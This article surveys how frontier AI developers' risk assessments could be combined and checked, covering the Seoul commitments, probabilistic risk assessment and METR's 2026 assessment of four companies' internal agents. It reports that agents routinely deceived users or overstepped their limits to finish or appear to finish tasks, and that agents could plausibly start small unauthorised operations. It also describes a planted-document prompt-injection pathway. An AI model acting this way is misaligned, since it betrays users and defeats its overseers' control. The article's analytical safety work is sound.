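# Combining AI developers' risk assessments and checking that they follow recommended risk-management practice

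## Why separate company assessments do not form one picture

A few companies, including Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and xAI, train the most capable general-purpose AI models. People who work on AI policy call them frontier developers. Each company assesses the risk that its own systems will contribute to a severe harm, such as a biological attack, a large cyberattack or an AI system acting outside human control. Each chooses its own method, does much of the testing itself and largely decides what to publish.

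For people outside these companies, it would be more useful to judge how much risk all of the systems pose together. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) states that overall catastrophic risk depends on the actions of several developers, "not just one". Researchers, governments and developers have therefore proposed or tried ways to combine the separate assessments, work out how much each developer adds to the total, and check that developers follow recommended practice.

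### What a risk assessment contains

A risk assessment is a reasoned judgement of how likely a harm is and how severe it would be, given the safeguards in place. Other industries have an established sequence of steps for making one. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) takes this sequence from international standards and applies it to AI.

The organisation first sets the scope and decides how much risk it will accept. It then identifies how its system could lead to harm. For example, somebody with little training could use a language model to make a biological weapon. The organisation analyses that risk by gathering evidence, mostly from testing the model, and estimating likelihood and severity. It evaluates the result by comparing it with the limit it set at the start. If the risk is too high, the organisation reduces it, for instance with filters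 that block dangerous requests, and then assesses it again. It releases the product only once the remaining risk is acceptable.

Under US aviation guidance cited by Ziosi and colleagues, failures that would prevent safe flight and landing should have a probability of no more than one in a billion per flight hour. Frontier AI developers rarely set numerical limits like this. They mostly assess what a model can do and set capability thresholds, which are levels of ability that call for stronger safeguards. Ziosi and colleagues describe these thresholds as a proxy for risk. A test can show that a model is able to help with a weapon, but not how many people would try to build one or what else would stand in their way.

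### Safety frameworks and the Seoul commitments

A developer sets out its thresholds and safeguards in a safety framework, a published policy on how it will identify, assess and reduce severe risks from its models. These frameworks usually have an "if-then" structure, according to *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025), a survey by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. If a model gains an ability that could enable extreme harm, then the developer has to judge whether its safeguards reduce the risk enough before it deploys the model or trains it further.

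Anthropic and OpenAI published the first safety frameworks in late 2023. The practice spread after a summit in Seoul in May 2024, where the British and South Korean governments announced that sixteen companies had agreed to voluntary commitments. The signatories included Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI in France and Zhipu AI in China. *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), archived in AGORA's collection of AI policy documents, committed each company to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in France, and to name the thresholds at which a severe risk would be intolerable. In the extreme case, the companies would not develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risk below those thresholds.

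Four more companies joined later. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, reported in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) that twelve developers had published frameworks by December 2025. Six of the others, including Mistral AI and Zhipu AI, had published nothing of the kind, according to METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*. IBM had only summarised its existing governance practices, and Samsung had published a framework for AI that runs on devices. A picture assembled from published frameworks therefore leaves out several developers.

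### Absolute, marginal and industry-wide risk

Developers and their critics use "risk" in at least three senses, and a good deal of confusion comes from sliding between them.

Suppose six households share a building with one street door, and each sometimes forgets to lock it. The absolute risk from one household, considered on its own, is the chance that a burglar gets in because that household left the door unlocked. Its marginal risk is how much its presence raises the chance of a burglary, given that the neighbours also forget. If the other five leave the door unlocked most nights, the sixth adds very little risk. Industry-wide risk corresponds to the chance that a burglar gets in, whichever household left the door unlocked.

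For AI, then, absolute risk is the risk that a developer's systems pose after its safeguards, without comparison to other developers. Marginal risk is the risk the developer adds, given the risk that other developers' systems would pose anyway. Industry-wide risk is the risk from all frontier developers together. All six households can truthfully report a small marginal risk while burglars come and go. Adding up the six absolute risks doesn't give the right total either, because on some nights two households forgot the same door. (The shared door fits misuse best, since an attacker may need only one model that helps. For an AI system that escapes its own developer's control, six separate houses would be closer.)

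Which sense a developer chooses affects what it allows itself to do. If a company measures its model only against what is already available, many small increases in risk can each seem negligible but add up to a large one. The Frontier Model Forum calls this "risk creep". A fixed standard, such as the tools that existed in 2023, avoids the problem, but the Forum objects that it could hold back a careful company while less careful rivals carry on. The outcome could be worse if companies also count the systems they expect their rivals to build. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) warns that each might then behave recklessly partly because it expects the others to. As a partial answer, Anthropic's policy commits the company to acknowledging when its models pose significant absolute risk, even where its marginal contribution may be small.

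### Combining, attributing and verifying

Combining assessments means estimating industry-wide risk from developers' separate reports. Finding a developer's contribution means estimating how that total would change if that company stopped developing AI or improved its safeguards. Verifying practice means checking whether developers follow recommended risk-management practices. Completing one of these tasks does not complete the others. An inspector could confirm that every company tests its models before release without learning the total risk, and an analyst could calculate a total from unchecked figures.

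Verifying a safeguard can mean checking whether the developer promised it, whether it is in place, or whether it works. For a filter that blocks requests for help with weapons, anyone can read the developer's safety framework to see whether it promises the filter. Checking that the filter runs on every product where the developer said it would requires access to systems and records that outsiders normally can't see. Finding out whether it works requires someone to try hard to get past it.

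Much of the public material concerns what companies promise to do. This includes published frameworks and, for the most part, scores of those frameworks, such as those that *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave to twelve developers. The Seoul text distinguishes a framework's adequacy from a company's adherence to it, and calls for companies to explain what part outsiders play in assessing each. Anthropic plans to commission a third party about once a year to review whether it kept its main procedural commitments. Under its policy, this review will cover "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes", so a clean result would show that the company followed its procedures but not whether they had made anybody safer.

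Evidence that safeguards work is limited. Ziosi and colleagues note that developers introduced many of their controls only recently, and that some lack a long record of real use. They cite a public competition in which participants compiled more than 60,000 successful attacks on current models from seven companies, including Amazon, Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI. That count doesn't give a failure rate, but it shows that confirming a safeguard is running is weak evidence that it works.

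### Why the assessments do not line up

The first mismatch between developers' latest assessments is in the threats they cover. In METR's comparison, Meta's framework covered cybersecurity and chemical and biological risks. Google DeepMind's also covered harmful manipulation, the automation of AI research, and misalignment, meaning AI systems that pursue aims their developers did not intend. Cohere's dealt with malware, child sexual exploitation and discriminatory outputs, among other things. If a company's material omits a threat, that is not evidence that the risk is low, because the company may not have assessed it.

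Developers set different thresholds even when they cover the same threat. The wording below, on biological and chemical weapons, comes from METR's December 2025 collection, and the comparison points for Microsoft and Meta come from the Frontier Model Forum's June 2025 survey.

| Developer and threshold | Who gets the help | What the help leads to | Compared with |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, "High" | Anyone with a basic relevant technical background | Creating a known biological or chemical threat | Tools available in 2021 |
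| Google DeepMind, "uplift level 1" | Actors with low to medium resources | Additional expected harm at severe scale | A world without generative AI |
| Microsoft, "High" | A medium-skilled person, for a known threat; an expert, for a novel one | Developing and delivering the threat | Current tools, including models anyone can download |
| Meta, first outcome | Actors of low and moderate skill | Spread of known weapons of medium impact | Existing tools, including other frontier models |

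The baseline in the last column can change the result of an assessment. If a new model is exactly as useful to an attacker as a rival's model already on the market, it could be a large step beyond the tools of 2021 but add nothing compared with other frontier models. OpenAI and Meta could therefore reach opposite results even if both apply their own definitions correctly.

At the Seoul summit, 27 nations agreed to develop shared risk thresholds, according to the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*. A year later, the Frontier Model Forum still described the choice of baseline as an open question that would benefit from harmonised practice. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic were planning a safety standards body without government oversight and hoped to launch it by the end of 2026 or early in 2027, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety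 Group Takes Shape*.

Company assessments are also hard to combine because they cover different models at different times. Anthropic has committed to publishing a risk report every three to six months, each describing the situation at a date up to 30 days before publication. The reports cover its public models and some that only its staff use, whereas another developer may issue a document with a single new model. Developers also revise their risk frameworks. METR's *Published company policies* lists nine versions of Anthropic's framework since September 2023, five of them from 2026. By July 2026 Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and xAI had also published or updated fuller frameworks, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), a scorecard from a nonprofit concerned with AI risk.

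The tests behind these assessments also vary widely in rigour and scope, according to Ziosi and colleagues, and small changes in the wording of a prompt can shift their results. Some tests give the model less computing time, fewer attempts or weaker tools than it might have in real use, and so understate what it can do. If one company reports a worrying result and another a reassuring one, the difference may come from the tests. Companies can also state their conclusions in different forms. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, for example, lets a developer express a risk as a word such as "moderate" or as a range of probabilities, and nobody can combine the two without first agreeing on a common scale.

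A developer also has a reason to conclude that its risks are low, because crossing a threshold can add costs or delay a release. According to *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (2025), companies may underestimate risks to stay below their thresholds, "whether intentionally or unintentionally". The survey recommends thresholds that outsiders can verify.

Outsiders trying to verify the assessments see only part of the material. The Seoul commitments let a company withhold information if publishing it would increase risk, or would reveal sensitive commercial details to a degree disproportionate to the public benefit. Anthropic's policy allows cuts for legal, intellectual property, public safety and privacy reasons, with a notice wherever the company has removed something. Some of this withholding is sensible, since a full account of how a model could help build a weapon would itself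 be dangerous. But a reader comparing two public reports can't tell whether the missing passages would have changed the comparison.

### Several risks within one developer

Assessing risks together is difficult even within one company. A developer faces biological, cyber and other risks at once, and someone has to decide whether the combination is acceptable. Ziosi and colleagues found that developers' safety frameworks tend to judge each risk separately, while the criteria for judging several risks together are "often absent or left implicit". Their finding concerns the risks of one developer's system, and combining risks across several developers is a further step.

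Established risk management has methods for this. The simplest is a weighted sum, which gives more weight to the most relevant hazards. More elaborate methods account for one risk contributing to another. A third approach lets an organisation accept one risk if it has reduced risk elsewhere by at least as much. Ziosi and colleagues found little research on whether any of these methods carries over to frontier AI, where the harms include deaths, financial losses, discrimination and the erosion of public trust. It is also unclear whether one unacceptable risk should make the whole system unacceptable, however well the developer has handled the others.

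They leave open the choice of criteria and, as a separate question, how to measure risk in a way that allows comparison between developers and shows whether risk is building up across the industry. They deliberately propose no solution to either. Anyone who wants to judge the industry as a whole may therefore have to start by making an overall judgement for each company, without the company having explained how to make it.

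## Probabilistic risk assessment as a common scale for several developers

Estimating probabilities is one way to judge every company on the same scale. Probabilistic risk assessment, or PRA, breaks a possible accident into steps, estimates how likely each step is, and works out from these how likely and how severe the outcome would be. The aerospace industry took it up during the Apollo programme. In 1975 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission published a study of reactor accidents, which *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) describes as the first large-scale use of fault trees and event trees. A fault tree works back from an accident to the combinations of failures that could cause it, and an event tree follows what could happen after one failure.

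Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, applied the technique to general-purpose AI and called the result "PRA for AI". They had to change the technique because engineers can diagram a power grid and combine the failure rates of its transformers and breakers, but nobody can divide a language model into parts with known failure rates. Developers also retrain their models, and a model may fail in ways its designers did not foresee.

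### How an assessment works

Assessors first record the system, its safeguards and the period the assessment will cover, such as one year or five. They then choose one of eleven protocols, which range from a quick review of broad groups of hazards to a detailed study of how hazards interact.

The assessors then look for hazards using a taxonomy with four top-level categories. Capabilities are what the system can do, such as planning. Domain knowledge covers the subjects it has information about, such as biochemistry. Affordances are what its surroundings allow, such as unrestricted internet access. Impact domains are what could be harmed, whether individuals, society or the biosphere. For each entry, the assessors suppose that the feature reaches the highest level plausible for the system while everything else stays fixed, and ask what harm becomes possible.

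The assessors look for harm that an AI system could cause both when it works well and when it fails. A system that plans well could help somebody attack critical infrastructure, while one with a flawed model of cause and effect could lead to disastrous decisions at a nuclear plant. The assessors cannot list every hazard, so they sample widely. Wisakanto and colleagues defend this choice as "a mediocre answer to the right question", while accepting that it makes the analysis of each hazard shallower.

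Next, the assessors trace a pathway from the system to the harm. In one example from the paper, an AI system answers questions using a store of outside documents. An attacker plants a document containing hidden instructions. The system adds it to the store, retrieves it during a routine query, follows the instructions and sends private data to someone who should not have it. Assessors can trace this pathway forward from the system's abilities or backward from the breach. Doing both helps them find steps they had missed.

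The assessors then estimate how likely the whole chain is from the likelihood of its steps. In simplified form:

P(harmful scenario) = P(capability exists) × P(misuse | capability exists) × P(harm | misuse)

The vertical bar means "given that". With invented figures of 50%, 10% and 20%, the scenario would have a probability of 1%.

Assessors use different kinds of evidence for different steps. If testers who attack a model's safeguards get past a filter in 30% of attempts, the assessors would treat that figure as partial evidence about one step and consider how closely the test resembled real use. Benchmark results, expert judgement and a developer's own safety arguments can inform other steps. The method combines this evidence into estimates of absolute risk that people can compare.

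Wisakanto and colleagues don't expect exact probabilities. Assessors place each scenario in one of nine likelihood bands, most of which span a factor of ten, and one of six severity levels. The lowest severity level starts at one death and the highest at 500 million, with rough equivalents for financial, environmental and other damage. A table then converts each pair into a risk level from 0 to 9. This is its most serious corner:

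| Likelihood over the period | Devastating (40,000 or more deaths) | Extreme (3.5 million or more) | Globally catastrophic (500 million or more) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% to 100% | 8 | 9 | 9 |
| 1% to 10% | 7 | 8 | 9 |
| 0.1% to 1% | 6 | 7 | 8 |
| 0.01% to 0.1% | 5 | 6 | 8 |

The method handles uncertainty mainly through the bands. Assessors must also record their evidence and assumptions, and how much the result would change if an important assumption were different. When members of a team disagree widely, they compare their reasoning and revise their estimates. If differences remain, the team uses the highest estimate to avoid understating the risk.

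The workbook, a spreadsheet, collects the results in a report card. The card shows the highest risk level that any scenario received, both within each group of hazards and overall. The spreadsheet also keeps the full list of scenarios and reasons.

The tool is at an early stage. The PRA for AI website dates version 0.9.1-alpha to November 2024, and in 2025 it still listed a detailed case study of a foundation model among its upcoming updates. Experts who reviewed the method liked that it breaks scenarios into steps and asked for exercises to train assessors. Wisakanto and colleagues leave measuring the consistency between assessors to future studies, although a common scale depends on that consistency more than on anything else in the design.

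### From one system to several developers

Wisakanto and colleagues built the method to assess one AI system at a time, or at most one product line. They intend people to compare the results for different systems, but anyone who wanted to combine those results into an industry-wide figure would have to add several things to the method.

The estimates would have to describe the same event over the same period. A 2% chance over five years is about 0.4% a year, so two companies could both report 2% while their annual risks differ by a factor of five. Each estimate would also have to cover everything the developer runs, including models that only its staff use. The companies would need a rule for counting events that involve more than one company's models. If an attacker plans with one company's model and writes code with another's, both companies might count the attack, or neither might.

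To combine developers' assessments, an analyst would need the probabilities of the separate scenarios and some account of how the scenarios are connected. The report card would be unsuitable for this because it keeps only the highest risk level. For example, one developer with a 2% chance of causing a catastrophe in the "extreme" column would score 8. Five such developers would together have about a 9.6% chance of causing it if their failures were independent, and would still score 8. A sixth would raise the combined chance above 10% and the score to 9.

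### An illustration with three developers

Suppose that developers A, B and C have yearly chances of 2%, 1% and 0.5% of causing the same catastrophe. These figures are invented for illustration.

If the three are independent, meaning that a failure at one makes a failure at another neither more nor less likely, the chance that none of them fails is 0.98 × 0.99 × 0.995. The chance that at least one fails is therefore:

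1 − 0.98 × 0.99 × 0.995 = 3.47%

The total assumes that the developers' failures are independent, but without that assumption it would still lie between 2% and 3.5%. It can't be lower than 2% because A alone causes the catastrophe that often, and it would be exactly 2% if B and C failed only in years when A failed too. It would reach 3.5%, the sum of the three figures, if no two developers ever failed in the same year. In general, the total is at least the largest single probability and at most the sum of them all.

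Dependence has a much larger effect on the chance of several failures at once. If A and B are independent, the chance that both fail in a given year is 0.02 × 0.01, or 0.02%. If B fails only when A does, the chance is 1%, fifty times as high. The table also includes a case in between, in which a shared cause with a yearly chance of 0.3% makes all three fail and their other failures are independent.

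| How the failures are related | At least one fails | A and B both fail | All three fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never two in the same year | 3.5% | 0% | 0% |
| Independent | 3.47% | 0.02% | 0.0001% |
| Shared cause at 0.3% a year, otherwise independent | 2.88% | 0.31% | 0.30% |
| As much overlap as possible | 2% | 1% | 0.5% |

A shared cause lowers the chance of at least one failure, but the average number of failures is the same in every row, at 3.5 per century, because more of them happen together. If one failure is already as bad as possible, the column for at least one failure is the most relevant. The other columns matter if two disasters in the same year would be more than twice as bad as one, for instance because hospitals and emergency services could cope with only one.

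Risks at different AI developers might have common causes. Companies train their models by similar methods, so a flaw in one method could give several models the same dangerous tendency. They also buy from some of the same suppliers, so an attacker who broke into one cloud provider might reach more than one developer. A group able to steal one company's model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, might steal another's in the same campaign.

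The strength of such links is an open question. Wisakanto and colleagues say that the field still needs methods for modelling correlated failures across AI systems. Jackson and colleagues say that even in risk models for a single system, most current work assumes that the inputs are independent, which is rarely justified. For example, an AI model that is good at writing malware is probably also good at avoiding detection.

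Copulas and Bayesian networks, both listed in *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025), are mathematical tools that can model how developers' risks are linked. A copula is a function that joins separate probability distributions and specifies how they move together. A Bayesian network is a diagram of linked events in which the probability of each event depends on the events that lead to it. An analyst could include one event for "a group steals model weights" and connect it to every developer that the group might steal from. Finding the numbers is difficult because somebody would have to judge how closely each pair of developers is linked. Three developers form three pairs, but the twelve that had published safety frameworks by December 2025 form 66.

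The formula gives the total without dividing it among the developers, a separate problem that Anthropic's Risk Reports address for one company.

### Several reactors on one site

Nuclear engineers have faced a similar problem with power stations that have more than one reactor. For a long time they mostly assessed each reactor alone. When they wanted a risk figure for the whole site, they often added up the reactors' figures or combined them in some other simple way, according to the foreword to a research report from the IAEA, the UN's nuclear agency. The foreword notes several limitations, including that this method can miss complex interactions between reactors during an accident.

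The March 2011 accident at Japan's Fukushima Daiichi plant involved several reactors at once. The OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *Status of Site-Level (Including Multi-Unit) Probabilistic Safety Assessment Developments* draws the lessons that reactors and fuel stores on the same site can affect one another when the same event hits them, and that overlapping accidents can overload the equipment and emergency crews the reactors share. Someone assessing a single reactor could easily assume that the whole emergency team would be free to help.

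The IAEA then worked out how to extend engineers' existing assessments to whole sites. An early IAEA report, which the agency describes as the first attempt to do this, proposed measures of site-wide risk. The IAEA's *Multi-unit Probabilistic Safety Assessment* (2023) is a fuller guide. It gives a detailed method for the first stage of analysis, damage to the reactor core, but describes only a path forward for the last stage, the consequences for people and the environment. NucNet's *First draft due for publication in 2020 says IAEA* (2019) reported that regulators in some countries already required assessments of this kind, although the IAEA called them challenging to carry out.

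One lesson from the nuclear industry that carries over to AI is that a shared cause need not affect everyone equally. An expert quoted in the trade magazine Nuclear Engineering International pointed out that one earthquake could affect neighbouring reactors differently, because ground conditions can vary over a few hundred metres. A stolen training method or a new way of getting round safeguards could likewise be serious for one AI developer and harmless to another. The same article raises the possibility that regulators would miss the combined effect of two or four small releases of radiation, each below the legal limit. Several AI developers that each stay under their own thresholds could create the same problem.

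The precedent is weaker evidence that anyone could do this for AI soon. Reactors on one site stand on known ground and use shared equipment that engineers can inspect. AI developers are rivals that keep their training methods and security arrangements secret, and an outsider would need to know about both to judge what the developers have in common. Even with these advantages, nuclear engineers needed more than a decade after Fukushima to develop a detailed method for only part of the problem.

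### Running the same tests on everyone's models

A simpler approach is to run the same tests on every company's released models, without estimating probabilities. Concordia AI, a Chinese AI safety organisation, does this on its Frontier AI Risk Monitoring Platform. *10 key insights from the Frontier AI Risk Monitoring* summarises the platform's first results, from the third quarter of 2025. They covered models from 15 developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek, and four kinds of risk: cyberattacks, biological weapons, chemical weapons and loss of control.

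Some of the tests measure dangerous abilities, and others measure safeguards. On CyBench, a set of hacking exercises, the best score rose from 25 to 40 in a year. Only 40% of the models scored above 80 on a test of how well they resist 31 techniques for getting round their refusals. The platform also calculates a Risk Index for each kind of risk. Over the year, the highest index that any model had reached rose by 17% for chemical risks, 31% for cyberattacks, 38% for biological risks and 50% for loss of control. OpenAI's GPT models and Anthropic's Claude models had low and stable indices, while the loss-of-control index for xAI's Grok models rose sharply.

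Those figures are now a year old. In May 2026, Concordia AI's newsletter *AI Safety in China* reported that safeguards against misuse were improving but safety against loss of control had stagnated. In August, a few weeks after Concordia launched a second version of the platform, the newsletter reported that risk indices had risen severalfold.

Common tests remove some of the mismatches between company assessments because every model gets the same questions about the same threats. Nobody has to rely on developers to report their own results. The tests also require far fewer resources than a full PRA, so Concordia can repeat them to track changes over time.

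But a test score, like a capability threshold, is only a proxy for risk, because it leaves out the attackers and the defences they would face. A 50% rise in a Risk Index does not mean that a catastrophe has become 50% more likely. An analyst also cannot put three index scores into the formula above, because they are not probabilities.

The scores can understate or overstate risk. Like developers' own tests, they may understate what a model can do, and a model may behave differently when it can tell that it is being tested. But a model could also do very well on questions about weapons and still give little help to somebody without a laboratory. Tests of released models leave out internal deployment, and a developer's most capable system may not be available to the public.

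Test scores can still inform a risk estimate. Jackson and colleagues describe a method by Malcolm Murray, of the nonprofit SaferAI, and others. It starts with the risk that a particular kind of attack poses without AI. Experts then look at a model's test scores, including CyBench for cyberattacks, and estimate how much such a model would change the number of attackers, how often they attack, their chance of success at each step and the damage they do. A computer simulation combines these estimates into a range for the expected yearly damage. If the same experts did this for every developer, the common tests would supply evidence for a common scale, though converting scores into probabilities would still depend on the experts' judgement.

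### Are the probabilities too uncertain to combine?

Critics can object that no one knows the probabilities. An insurer can check a model of flood risk against records of floods, but the catastrophes that AI risk models describe have not happened. Jackson and colleagues say that nobody can therefore show that such a model is valid, and that waiting for the evidence would defeat the model's purpose. Where data are scarce, small changes in the assumptions can produce large changes in the result. Participants in the workshop behind their paper also worried that a more detailed model could give a false sense of accuracy.

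Wisakanto and colleagues concede much of this. People are bad at telling one very low probability from another, few have the right expertise, and two teams may arrive at different figures. The quality of an estimate also depends on whether the assessors are honest and whether they have a reason to want a particular answer, as a developer's own staff may.

A developer that releases a model has judged its risk to be low enough, whether it writes "0.1%", "low" or nothing. If it writes a number and shows the steps behind it, others can see which step they disagree with. Wisakanto and colleagues argue that an order-of-magnitude estimate with reasons is a better basis for a decision than a statement that a harm is "plausible".

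A developer can also state how unsure it is. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) recommends giving each quantity as a range of plausible values to avoid the overconfidence of a single figure. Ziosi and colleagues point out that risk management standards allow assessments in words, bands or numbers. METR used words for its joint judgement of four companies.

This reply is a convincing case for stating estimates, but a less convincing one for combining them, because errors in separate estimates can add up. In the illustration, the total could vary only between 2% and 3.5%, depending on how the three developers' risks were related. But if all three estimates were ten times too low because the assessors shared a blind spot, the true total would be about 32%, assuming independence. If they were all ten times too high, it would be 0.35%. Using one method for every company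 makes the results easier to compare, but it also makes a shared mistake of this kind more likely.

The problem remains if the developers publish only bands. A's 2% falls in the band from 1% to 10%, C's 0.5% falls in the band from 0.1% to 1%, and B's 1% is on the border between them. If B chose the lower band, the total could be anything from 1% to 12%. If B chose the higher one, it could be as much as 21%. Taking the highest estimate in each team also biases the total upward, while leaving out scenarios that nobody thought of biases it downward. Jackson and colleagues report that, because of these missing scenarios, many current methods may in effect give a lower limit on the risk.

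Even a combined estimate this rough can help with some decisions. Suppose a government would accept a yearly risk of 2.5%. Each of the three developers in the illustration would be within that limit on its own, but their combined risk would exceed it if their failures were independent, and would stay within it only if their failures overlapped heavily. Assessing each developer separately would miss this problem. If the limit were 1%, A's estimate alone would exceed it, regardless of how the three were connected. However, Jackson and colleagues suggest that setting or enforcing thresholds may call for cautious, upper-end estimates, while a rougher estimate may be enough to decide which safeguards to improve first.

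They also favour using several risk models with different assumptions, as climate scientists do. Two models might give very different estimates of the expected damage but rank safeguards in the same order by how much of it they would prevent. The ranking would be useful even if both estimates were wrong.

Researchers can also check parts of an estimate. In an uplift study, they set novices a task such as a hacking challenge, give some of them access to an AI model, and measure how much the model helps. The result can show whether the assessors were roughly right about one step towards a catastrophe, though it can't confirm the probability of the catastrophe itself. If several developers' estimates rely on the same step, one study could correct them all.

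## METR's joint assessment of four companies

In February 2026 METR began a joint assessment of four rival developers, describing risk in words rather than probabilities. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) covers Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI as they were between 16 February and 16 March. It assesses only the risk that AI agents working inside these companies might act against their developers' intentions. An agent is an AI system that carries out tasks on a computer by itself, such as writing and running code. The assessment did not cover misuse by outsiders, for example to make a biological weapon.

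A few months earlier, METR's *Progress Report* (2025), covering September to November, described a plan to assess each company separately and then combine the results into a public judgement of whether the industry as a whole posed a significant near-term risk of losing control of its AI. METR estimated that the work could make good use of about $5 million in 2026. Neal & Leroy (2026), the law firm that advised METR on the agreements, described the result as the first independent assessment of this risk across the industry. The full report is more than 300 pages long.

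### The procedure

Each company first gave METR access to its most capable internal model or models, whether or not they were public. The access included the models' raw chains of thought, the text a model writes while working through a problem. An assessor can use that text to examine how a model arrived at an action as well as the action itself.

The companies also gave METR information it could not have got from testing. They described what their models could do, how their staff used and monitored AI internally, and how fast the technology was progressing.

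METR then wrote a private report for each company. Each company decided which of its non-public information METR could publish, and could remove details or make them anonymous. METR then wrote the public report and released it on 19 May.

In the pilot, METR could release the public report without the companies' approval, which it had needed to publish evaluations under some earlier arrangements. It sent the companies a draft a week before publication and made minor corrections and additions in response to their comments. A company could still keep a fact about itself out of the report, but it could not stop METR from publishing a conclusion based partly on that fact.

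### Why METR assessed whole companies

Most outside testing concerns one model around the time of its release. METR's assessment was entity-based, meaning it covered a whole company and its use of AI at a given time. A developer may use a model internally for months before releasing it, or may never release it. A test at release would come too late to prevent any harm the model had already caused inside the company.

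The risk also depends on the company's own systems. In *Landmark new METR report* (2026), a video from the careers-advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours, Rob Wiblin explained that testing a model alone misses the opportunities that the company's technical set-up gives the model. Two companies could run equally capable models and face different risks because one had better safeguards.

METR designed the exercise to be repeatable at intervals. Even when a company releases nothing, its staff may give agents more work, change the safeguards or start using a stronger model. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) called periodic company assessments much more promising for this kind of risk than assessments of a single model at release. It added that the breadth of the analysis and the depth of access had allowed METR to state a limit on the risk without the caveats its earlier projects had needed.

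The design also removes some of the mismatches between developers' own assessments, because the same assessor examined all four companies for the same threat over the same four weeks. But the result describes only one point in time, and it was already two months old when METR published it.

### Means, motive and opportunity

METR sorted its evidence into means, motive and opportunity, terms familiar from criminal investigations. Means covered which harmful actions agents were able to take, motive covered whether they might attempt them, and opportunity covered whether an attempt could succeed despite the company's safeguards. An agent would need all three to cause harm, so a company can reduce the risk by removing any one of them.

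To assess means, METR used six benchmarks, including four of its own, and eight open-ended challenge tasks. It also considered the companies' accounts of how they used agents and public information about AI's performance in real work. One benchmark, MirrorCode, which METR built with the research group Epoch AI, requires an agent to recreate a complex program in a different programming language without seeing the original code. Agents completed some of these tasks that would take a person weeks. They did much worse on challenges that required strategic judgement or an understanding of an opponent.

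To assess motive, METR collected incidents from developers' public documents, the companies' private reports and its own tests. It rated each incident on how far the agent knowingly went beyond what the user intended and how deceptive the agent was. Agents facing hard tasks routinely deceived people or overstepped their limits to finish the task or appear to have finished it. But outside artificial scenarios, METR knew of no agent that had taken egregious action to gain long-term power.

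METR gave little weight to benchmarks of a model's tendency to misbehave, or to staged demonstrations of misbehaviour. Real incidents are better evidence of what agents do at work, but METR could count only those that somebody had noticed and reported. A company that searches its records carefully may therefore find more incidents than one that has the same problem but hardly looks.

Opportunity depends most on the individual company. To assess it, METR used what each company disclosed about its safeguards, its own experiments, and a test by a staff member who had worked inside Anthropic. METR's evidence was uneven because it had no comparable inside test at the other three companies.

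METR drew six key facts and an overall judgement from all this. It concluded that agents inside these companies could plausibly have started small operations without human knowledge or permission, but could not have made those operations highly robust against efforts to stop them.

### How four assessments became one

METR made a general statement about the four companies' internal agents and did not use a formula to combine results across the companies. According to 80,000 Hours, the finding that small unauthorised operations were possible applied at all four.

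The upper limit in METR's conclusion is easier to combine across companies than the finding of plausibility. If the limit on what agents could do is correct for each of the four companies, it is correct for all of them together, whether or not failures at one company are linked to failures at another. Such links were a serious difficulty for the numerical method.

METR's finding that a small unauthorised operation was plausible does not establish the combined risk across the four companies. If each company independently had a 5% chance of such an operation in a given period, the chance of at least one would be about 19%. If "plausible" meant a 1% chance at each company, it would be about 4%. The 5% and 1% figures are invented, and METR published no probabilities that would let a reader choose between them.

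Because METR assessed all four companies, a word such as "plausibly" is more likely to have the same meaning throughout. However, one mistake could affect all four judgements, as it could with a shared numerical method. METR also had to judge something that had not been observed at scale, and another assessor with the same evidence might have reached a different conclusion.

### Limits that METR states

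METR wrote that the pilot "was not designed to provide robust accountability". Any company could leave without public notice until it approved the use of its non-public information, so readers can't tell whether another company started and then left. A company that expected an embarrassing result would have had the strongest reason to leave.

METR reported a redaction only if it judged the missing information highly relevant to its conclusions about risk. It stated that no other redacted information was important to those conclusions. It acknowledged that this judgement was subjective, and that companies had removed some interesting details supporting its main claims without the text noting the removal. Readers have to trust METR's judgement, because only METR and the company have seen the redacted material.

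METR also depends on good working relationships with the companies. It said this affected the design of the pilot, including the option to leave silently, and many smaller decisions. It set a fairly high bar for objecting to a redaction. It sometimes left out an unflattering claim because it was neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to the main assessment. It also tried not to invite comparisons between the companies on capabilities or safety.

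A reader who commented on METR's summary argued that the evaluator needs the relationship more than the company needs the evaluation. The terms of the pilot support this view. METR accepts no funding from AI companies and no donations from employees of frontier developers, which removes one reason to please them. But it uses substantial free access to the companies' models, and a company that dislikes a report can refuse to take part in the next one.

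METR stands by its conclusions despite these limits. It also says that future assessments, whether its own or others', should have clearer standards for what companies disclose to the assessor and to the public.

### No ranking and no individual shares

Because METR avoided comparisons, a government could not use the public report to rank the four companies or find out which most needed better safeguards. The private reports may contain evidence on this, but METR wrote each one for a single company. The lack of a ranking probably made it easier for companies to join, since none risked coming last.

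The report also can't show how much each company contributes to the total risk, because METR published neither a numerical total nor separate figures for the companies. In the earlier illustration, calling a catastrophe "plausible" at all three developers would be accurate but would hide that A's risk was four times C's.

The assessment covers only four companies and leaves out most of the twelve developers with published safety frameworks. xAI, Microsoft and Amazon are absent, as are Chinese developers such as DeepSeek. The findings are weak evidence about other developers, because an agent's opportunities depend on the systems of the company that runs it. The four companies also volunteered. Those that did not take part may have weaker safeguards, or weaker models that pose less risk, and readers cannot tell from the report. METR's judgement is therefore best read as applying only to four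 large developers, although METR calls the publication "industry-level".

### The repeat planned for late 2026

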